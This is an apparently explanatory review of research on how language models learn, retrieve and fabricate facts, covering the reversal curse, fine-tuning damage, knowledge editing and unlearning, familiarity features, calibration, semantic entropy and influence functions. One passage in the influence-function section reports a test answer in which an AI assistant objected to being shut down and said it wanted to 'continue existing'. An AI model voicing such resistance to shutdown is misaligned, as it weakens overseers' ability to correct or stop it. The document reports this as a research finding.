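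Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied the effect of repetition in real training text. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear rarely. For each question in a trivia test, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts overstate how often the training text provides the answer, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question.

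People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, so the model's difficulty with these questions does not seem to arise because they are inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, which suggests that those documents had caused the model's higher accuracy.

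Accuracy on rare facts improved with model size, but so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well. *CoLoTa* (2025) lists several other studies in which models had trouble with rare facts. The quadrillion-parameter estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia, because recent models had encoded many of them in tests by Calderon and colleagues.

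### Facts learned in one direction

A model that learns "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given only the description, a fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

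The training objective helps explain why a model may recall a fact in only one direction. When a person's name comes before a film in the training text, the model is trained to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Unlike a database, which can search the same record by either field, a model may be able to give a company's registration number but not identify the company from that number.

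Different training can reduce the reversal curse, a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it was trained on. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing passages. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. They point out that the problem persists even after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may never appear in the opposite order.

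### Teaching a finished model new facts

An organisation might fine-tune a model on the organisation's own facts to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the facts a model already has. They used real facts, partly because they worried that invented ones might behave differently. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S about each fact many times and classified the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

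The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. A copy trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that the original model had reliably got right when it was at its best point, early in training. After 50 passes through the training examples, it correctly answered only 55.8% of them. Stopping early avoided most of this loss, but the model had by then learned few of the unknown facts.

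Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar effect in their biography model. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover that knowledge but did not prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns barely changed, and the researchers traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a table linking names to facts.

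Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain what goes wrong in the results in that table. In their main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93% accuracy on known facts that were not in its fine-tuning data, then dropped to 78% as it learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts. They considered three explanations for the drop: the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact, it runs out of capacity, or new facts interfere with similar old ones.

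To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning the codes lowered it by at most 4. A habit of guessing or a lack of capacity should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so interference is the best explanation.

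Kaplan and colleagues describe the mechanism with a simple model of memory. The network represents each subject as a list of numbers, its key k, and the memory links each key to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by approximately

η × a × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan),

where η is the size of the training step and a depends on the answers. The last term, the dot product of the two keys, measures how similarly the network represents the two places. It is large for two city-like names and small for a city and a code. If enough of these changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" and the model puts Milan in the wrong country.

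One remedy is to penalise the model during fine-tuning when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, where new facts are incidental, lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. Normal post-training may therefore do much less damage than fine-tuning did in the controlled experiments.

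A fact that a model stops giving after fine-tuning may still be in its weights. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) points out that most earlier studies could not determine whether the model had lost the fact, could no longer retrieve it, or had given the right answer in wording that the grading missed.

### Correcting and removing facts

Editing methods deliberately make the kind of change that fine-tuning makes by accident. In outline, an editing method finds a layer that helps to recall the fact, works out the subject's key there, and calculates a small change to the weights that links the key to a new answer. The change is designed to keep the answers for other keys the same, but if two subjects have similar keys, an edit to one can still affect the other. Meng and colleagues popularised this approach in 2022 with a method that changes a single feed-forward layer. Editing this way takes much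 less computation than retraining.

An edit can also change too little. Suppose a company moves its headquarters from Paris to Madrid, and an editor updates the city. The model may have stored the company's country separately, so it may still give France as the country. A question that starts from Madrid also uses a different key, which the edit may not have changed. Gao and colleagues reported failures of this kind. In the experiments with invented biographies, when the employer always came before the work city, models linked the city to the employer and not to the person. An edit based on the person's name might then miss the link that produces the answer.

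Unlearning methods try to make a model lose chosen facts, for example to protect someone's privacy. These methods are usually tested by checking whether the model still states the facts, but a model can fail to recall a fact that it still stores. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. An organisation that has promised to delete someone's data therefore can't treat a chatbot's refusal as proof of deletion.

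A model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. Cheng and colleagues attributed such differences partly to new collections of web pages, which contain a lot of old material, and to imperfect removal of duplicates, which leaves many near-copies of outdated pages. The training experiments suggest that the rarity of recent facts also contributes. When developers stop collecting text, people have only begun to write about the most recent events, so those events are rare in the training data even if they later become famous. This may have contributed to the ten-month gap that Pęzik and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-120B. Fine-tuning on recent news could narrow such a gap, but might damage older facts about the same people and places.

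## Whether a model registers that it does not know

Zucchet and colleagues' biography model gave confident answers about people who were not in its training text, but it was more confident about people it had learned. Something in the network must therefore differ between recalling a fact and inventing one. If developers could detect this difference reliably, they could make a chatbot abstain instead of inventing an answer. Researchers have looked for this difference in models' answers and in their internal states, the numbers a network computes on the way to each token.

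### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for an internal difference between known and unknown entities. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

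At each point in a text, a layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks such lists into simpler parts, approximates x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers called a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text. Many directions correspond to something recognisable, and researchers call these features.

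Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of known entities it responded to minus the share of unknown ones. A feature that responded to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four kinds. One responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, and a non-existent song, "Turquoise Submarine".

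A feature could accompany refusals without causing them, so the researchers also changed the features' strength. When they added the "unknown" direction to x, the chat version of the smaller model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even one about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they added the "known" direction. The additions were large, about twice the size of x, and the effects were weaker in a bigger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

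The features came from the pretrained model, before it had learned to refuse, so post-training seems to have reused an existing familiarity signal for refusal. The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that fetch a subject's attributes attend less to unfamiliar names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to familiar names too.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it responded that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named seemingly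 random sports, including chess.

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested detail is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers' reconstruction has three steps:

1. Karpathy's name activates features for known entities and known answers, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's does.
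2. These features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so Haiku starts to answer.
3. Once it has started, the most plausible continuation wins. Haiku associates Karpathy with deep learning, and this is one of the best-known papers in that field.

When the researchers weakened the familiarity features enough, Haiku declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. This mechanism may help explain fabricated references, because a model can recognise a scientist or a judge without having stored what that person wrote.

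The reconstruction is based on a handful of prompts, and the researchers describe it as incomplete. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan. Factors other than knowledge also affect the signal. When Haiku played the role of a child, its "I don't know" features became more active on a question it could otherwise answer.

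### Reading truthfulness from internal states

Recognising a name is not the same as recognising a true statement. To look for the latter, researchers train a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier like the ones that Allen-Zhu and Li used to find out where a model had linked people to their employers. They run a model on statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", and record its internal state h at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

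P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. The test is whether the probe also works on statements that were not used to train it.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports that early probes were right 60–80% of the time. The paper compares 18 ways of checking a claim, nearly all of them without search, using nine collections of claims and three small open models. Its own method, INTRA, uses the model's internal states for every token of the claim and combines probes from the middle third of the layers.

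Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.69 |
| Asking the small model to rate the claim | 0.72 |
| INTRA | 0.73 |
| Asking the small model, with five search snippets | 0.78 |
| Asking the much larger GPT-4.1 | 0.84 |

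On average, INTRA was barely better than asking the model. Its results varied by model. On Llama 3.1 it matched the method with search snippets in about a twentieth of the computing time, but on Microsoft's Phi-4 three older probes did better. One of those older probes did well on the simple statements its designers had used but failed on claims from longer generated texts. Evidently, a probe can learn what true statements look like in one collection without learning to recognise truth in general.

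In a separate test, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its strength just before the model answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, similar to the previous score. These signals are much better than chance, but they would miss many false claims and flag many true ones.

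### Right answers that a model does not give

A model's internal states can also favour the right answer while it gives a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this hidden knowledge and measures it by comparing the facts a model encodes internally with those it expresses. All the models in the study had some. In an extreme case, a model scored perfectly on the internal measure for a question but was very unlikely to produce the right answer even once in repeated attempts. Calderon and colleagues found that failures to recall encoded facts made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their Wikipedia questions.

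The form of a request alone can block recall. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model completed 99.7% of the facts it had learned when the request had the form of the training sentences, and none when the request was a list. Copying a single internal state from the sentence version into the list version raised accuracy from 0% to 96%, and copying in the other direction lowered it from 99.7% to 2%. A random state of the same size restored nothing, so the effect did not come from simply disturbing the network.

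Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability the right answer had when a model began to give a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all accepted forms of the answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and the total for all forms was 0.50. But "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, had 0.31, so a program that always picks the most likely token chose it, although the right answer was more probable overall.

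An error is called a commitment failure if the right answer had a total of at least 0.2. In nine models post-trained to follow instructions, commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model made 2,559 errors on 3,000 questions, of which 401 were commitment failures. The 70-billion-parameter model made 1,659 errors, of which 780 were commitment failures.

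These figures probably overstate how often the models had the right answer available. About 80% of the commitment failures began with a correct first token and then went wrong, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith", and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two. Commitment failures with a wrong first token are better evidence that the right answer was available, but they made up only 3–10% of all wrong answers.

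Several researchers describe confident errors in terms of attractor basins, which are regions of a system's possible states that it tends to return to after a small disturbance. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) applies this idea to the network's internal state as it generates an answer, with one basin for the correct answer and another for the false one. Corrupting the state at a single step moved a correct answer into the false basin in 87.5% of cases, and the false basin was hard to leave. The random choice of the first token determined which basin the model entered. ChatGPT's expansion of PGGB may have gone wrong this way after it began with "Polynomial".

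*Hallucination Basins* (2026) proves that if a network spreads its attention almost evenly over the input, each layer shrinks the state's distance from the basin's centre by some factor. If every layer shrank it to 80% of its previous value, about 11% of the original distance would remain after ten layers. The result doesn't apply when attention is focused on a few words.

In a third version, learned facts form the basins instead, and a model fabricates when there is no basin for the question. In all these accounts, a network can give a false answer high probability, but they differ on whether that answer lies in a basin or outside all of them. For now, the basins are better treated as a useful image than as an established mechanism.

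### Signals in the answers

Most organisations can't inspect a commercial model's internal states, so they depend on signals in its output, such as token probabilities if the developer reveals them. Gemma 2 2B continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 73%, but its most probable answer for Michael Batkin is golf, at 12%. A low probability doesn't always indicate ignorance, because the probability may be split between several spellings of the same answer, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral.

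Users can also ask the model how confident it is. In the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, asking worked better than the scores based on token probabilities, but in languages other than English the models refused or gave similar non-answers in up to 58% of cases. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew various entities, it leaned towards "Yes" even for those it did not know.

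Models also tend to overrate their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic cause of poor calibration and proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. As a precaution, a user could paste the answer into a new conversation as somebody else's claim before asking how likely it is to be true.

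A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The simplest version asks twice and abstains if the answers differ. But comparing the exact text would treat "Wilmslow" and "Wilmslow, Cheshire" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. Typically a smaller language model does the grouping, by judging whether one answer implies another. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

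semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model answers the question "Where did Alan Turing die?" ten times.

| Answers | Group's share, p(c) | −p(c) × ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|
| "Wilmslow" (4 times), "Wilmslow, Cheshire" (twice) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| "Warrington" (3 times) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| "Manchester" (once) | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | **0.90** |

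Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Without the grouping, the two wordings of Wilmslow would count separately and raise the result from 0.90 to 1.28. The operator chooses a threshold above which the system abstains.

Semantic entropy works about as well as the better internal signals. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for it across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In the results they collected for other confidence signals, the best for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, while GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68–0.72 on biographies, which involve more obscure facts.

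### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training often worsens the calibration of a model's token probabilities, as it did for GPT-4. One reason is that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so training for high scores encourages guessing. Post-training on people's preferences can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to match the user's opinion.

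Yeom and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They looked at errors in which the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 but the first token was wrong. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In the pretrained versions, it stayed around 0.3. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older series than the others, so size is not the only difference, but the Llama models showed the same pattern. Instruction tuning apparently made larger models assign more probability to their answers, including wrong ones.

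Yeom and colleagues also trained probes to predict, before the model produces any token, whether its answer to a multiple-choice question will be wrong. The probes worked better on the instruction-tuned version at all four model sizes compared. Their AUROC was 0.61–0.87 for instruction-tuned models and 0.50–0.63 for pretrained Llama models. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers overconfident while its internal states still contain useful information about errors.

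Further training may also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on correct examples, including examples of judging its own answers, restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy but left the AUROC about the same, at 0.81. Fine-tuning on a maths dataset's original solutions lowered accuracy on that dataset from 92.5% to 83.1%, but using the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. These results come from a single small model, so the method may not work as well on the largest ones.

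### Certain and wrong

All of these outside signals depend on a model being less certain when it is wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that break this rule. They call them CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An error had to meet three conditions:

1. The model knew the fact. It consistently answered the plain question correctly, once when it always picked the likeliest token and five times when its choices were partly random.
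2. It answered the same question wrongly after a short introduction that had nothing to do with the fact.
3. Its certainty about the wrong answer was above a threshold.

One introduction, the "child setting", is a message from someone who has a big school project and wants help with the tricky parts. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Only the second says that guessing is better than leaving a question blank, so it is not entirely neutral.

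The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and a version of semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

Such errors were rare as a share of all questions. With the child introduction, the pretrained Mistral 7B model got 691 wrong out of 19,607 trivia questions it had previously answered correctly, or 3.5%. About a fifth of those errors were above the threshold of 0.5, or roughly one question in 140. The instruction-tuned version was more certain when it was wrong, and about a fifth of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly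 more certain.

Of the high-certainty errors that Mistral made on the trivia questions with either introduction, 28% occurred with both. Chance would produce about 5%, so the errors were not random.

In one example, the instruction-tuned Mistral correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child introduction it named J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. Two of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print are less convincing, because the answers counted as errors are arguably right. Molly Parker was marked wrong as the mother in *Lost in Space* because the reference answer was June Lockhart, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. "Species richness" was marked wrong as the measure of how many species live in an area because the reference answer was "biodiversity", although species richness is the more exact term. Simhi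 and colleagues had already filtered out 10–45% of the apparent errors as doubtful, but the true error rate is probably still somewhat lower than they report.

Agreement checks miss errors like the one about Harry Potter because they measure how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are true. If a model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 each time, ten answers will all agree about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and their semantic entropy will be zero. At a probability of 0.9, at least nine of the ten will agree about 74% of the time. When Simhi and colleagues tested three published ways of screening out uncertain answers, the one that counts distinct answers let through the most errors. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more correct answers.

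Rewording the question is a better check, at least for CHOKE errors, because the model answers the plain version correctly. But some of these errors persist when the introduction to the question changes, and a model that has stored only a false or outdated fact may repeat it however the question is worded. If asked ten times about lead in workers' blood, Llama could well have given the same outdated American thresholds each time.

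### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues conclude that models may never separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to abstain only when they should. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which particular answers are wrong. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

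To estimate how many right answers a model loses by abstaining, researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of questions wrongly and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 it would otherwise give per 1,000 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, far above what any method they found achieved on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

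Their alternative is metacognition, which they define as awareness of one's own uncertainty and the ability to act on it. In a conversation, the wording of an answer should therefore match the model's internal confidence. The model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer again, and "I am not sure" when it might give a conflicting one. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining would withhold about 60 right answers to avoid about 40 wrong ones, whereas hedging would give the user all 100 with a warning. A model with search tools could also use its confidence to decide when to look something up and how far to trust the result.

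Some researchers think a model can learn to word its answers to match its own confidence, because this requires access only to the model's internal state, which is available, and not to the outside world. Current models do this badly, and training them to do it is difficult. Different models store different facts, so a fixed set of training examples may teach a model to express doubt about a fact it has stored, or confidence about one it hasn't. A model could also learn to imitate doubt, for example by hedging about every rare name. A single confidence score also doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or the question is ambiguous.

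Yona and colleagues' proposal also limits the word "hallucination" to confident errors, so a properly hedged mistake would no longer count. Researchers have not agreed on this definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a review of definitions, places 25 of the 91 papers on text in the category that acknowledges expressed uncertainty or treats it as distinct. The narrower definition would lower a product's hallucination rate without making its answers more accurate. An organisation comparing products would therefore also need to know how many hedged answers were wrong.

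Yona and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that work on expressing uncertainty could divert effort from giving models more knowledge. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to expand models' knowledge, and that the two efforts complement each other.

Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative writing, and that a model could flag a single doubtful date in a long answer without hedging the rest. Only studies of readers can settle whether people would act on the warning.

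The third objection is that models may already contain a reliable signal of truth that better probes will find. The evidence on hidden knowledge gives this some support. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for the whole range of rare facts, and older probes performed poorly on new kinds of claims, which supports their caution. If better probes did succeed, models that abstain would withhold far fewer right answers.

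A model that expressed its uncertainty perfectly would still make some errors. Yona and colleagues call confident but wrong answers "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. More knowledge would not have fixed Mistral's answer about Harry Potter, because the model had already stored the publisher's name. It gave J.K. Rowling a probability of 0.99, so wording that matched its confidence would have contained no warning.

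## Attempts to trace an answer to its training source

When an answer shows no sign of doubt, like Mistral's about Harry Potter, a reader can still ask where the information came from. A language model's parameters don't record this. Researchers have tried to identify the source by calculation and by searching the training text, and some have trained models to name their sources.

### Why the parameters hold no record of sources

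For each of the many small adjustments in training, the training program works out the gradient g, which shows how the penalty would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. With θ for the full list of parameters and η for the size of each step, the finished model is

θ = θ₀ − η₁g₁ − η₂g₂ − … − η_T g_T.

A model's parameters hold only the combined result of all its training updates, so they don't show which text caused which change, just as a bank balance doesn't show which deposits produced it. Even a log of every update wouldn't fully trace an answer to its source, because each gradient depends on parameter values already shaped by earlier texts. For example, what a model learns from a biography of Turing depends on what it has already learned about English, London and dates.

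Each text changes many parameters, and each parameter contributes to many facts. The feed-forward layers, which Zucchet and colleagues found to be the site of damage when fine-tuning destroys old facts, show how this sharing works. Such a layer computes

output = φ(x · k₁)v₁ + φ(x · k₂)v₂ + … + b,

where x is the network's internal state, φ turns the match between x and a key k into a strength, v is the value that the layer adds in proportion to that strength, and b is a constant. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow the pattern. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many of these pairs as there are numbers in x. Because the output is a sum, one fact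 can depend on many pairs, and many other texts have shaped each of them.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact within a network. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "Alan Turing was born in", disturb its internal representation of the name until it no longer answers "London", and then restore the original state one point at a time. If restoring a point brings the answer back, they infer that it helps to carry the fact. This method pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that researchers could change a fact by editing weights elsewhere, and that causal tracing did not indicate which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another.

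Even a perfect map of where a model stores facts would not identify their sources. A value that favours "London" is a list of numbers that doesn't show whether the model learned the association from a biography, a quiz or a forum post.

### Two meanings of "source"

The source of an answer can mean the text that caused the model to give it or a text that supports it, and these may differ. For example, a model may answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is in Germany because a concert listing that doesn't mention the orchestra led it to associate Munich with Germany. An encyclopedia entry on the orchestra would support that answer even if it wasn't in the training data. Someone checking a fact needs a supporting text, while a developer trying to correct a model's errors needs to know the cause.

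Research on fact tracing has sometimes confused the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact with those that express the fact. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a method for attributing outputs to training data, defines the task as finding the examples that cause the model to generate a fact. But the benchmark it uses scores a method by whether it retrieves training texts that express the fact.

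### Calculating a text's influence

The most direct way to find out whether a text caused an answer is to retrain the model without it. Kandpal and colleagues did this once for a whole group of documents, but nobody can afford to do it for every text separately. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a text z on some measure f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is

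influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training penalty L on the text. It describes how the text pushes on each parameter.
- H⁻¹ converts that push into the movement that would result once the rest of the training data has pushed back. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty curves as the parameters change. Parameters move little in directions where it curves sharply and further where it is nearly flat.
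- ∇f(θ) describes how sensitive the answer is to each parameter.
- The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient.

Dividing the influence by N, the number of training texts, estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and training fits it to 1,000 numbers by minimising half the average squared distance to them. θ is then their average, say 50. If we add the number 150, the gradient of its loss is 50 − 150 = −100. H is 1, and if f is θ, the gradient of f is also 1. The influence is therefore 100, and dividing by 1,000 predicts that θ will rise by 0.1, to 50.1. The true new average is very close, at 50.0999.

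H is hard to use with language models because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes H far too large to store, let alone invert. H may also have no inverse, because many settings of the parameters can fit the training text equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

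Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models of that size. They replaced H with a related matrix that is always invertible once a small constant is added to its diagonal. They then treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part as a product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the two matrices have about 17 million entries in total, instead of 16 trillion. A further correction adjusts the scale in each direction.

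Researchers applied the method to models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one test answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down, saying it wanted to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the influential texts only shared words with the answer, such as a passage about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

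Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that no single text accounted for an answer. A small fraction of the training data supplied most of the influence, but any one passage contributed much less than the information in a typical sentence. On average, the influence was spread about evenly across the network's layers. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, which is independent evidence for the reversal curse.

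These estimates have serious limits. Earlier studies found that influence functions for neural networks poorly predict the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues accept this and interpret their results as estimates of a smaller, local adjustment to the finished parameters. They searched only a fraction of the training text, ignored post-training, and analysed only the feed-forward layers. The last restriction may matter less, because *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found in a test on a tiny model that attention parameters made up 25% of those analysed but supplied only 14.5% of the influence.

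### Influence compared with text search

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's entire pretraining data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens, and tested it with 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". Their method, TrackStar, computes each passage's gradient, corrects it with an approximation of the Hessian, and compresses it to 65,536 numbers. It then ranks passages by how closely their gradients match the direction of the answer's gradient. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

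They compared TrackStar with two methods that do not use the model. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gecko is a program that represents texts by their meaning. For each method, the researchers checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

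| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Plain text search was much better at finding passages that support an answer, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to give that answer when it trains on them. In a similar test with Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. This measure probably favours TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar compares gradients, which roughly predict the effect of the one extra training step used in the test. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the passage had been missing from the training data. But the gap is wide enough that it is unsafe to assume a text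 that supports an answer also caused it.

Many influential passages seem to reinforce general associations instead of stating the fact. For the correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a Californian professor also named Alemayehu. Some results were noise, such as the advertisement for a podcast about comics that ranked first for Cadillac's origins in Detroit.

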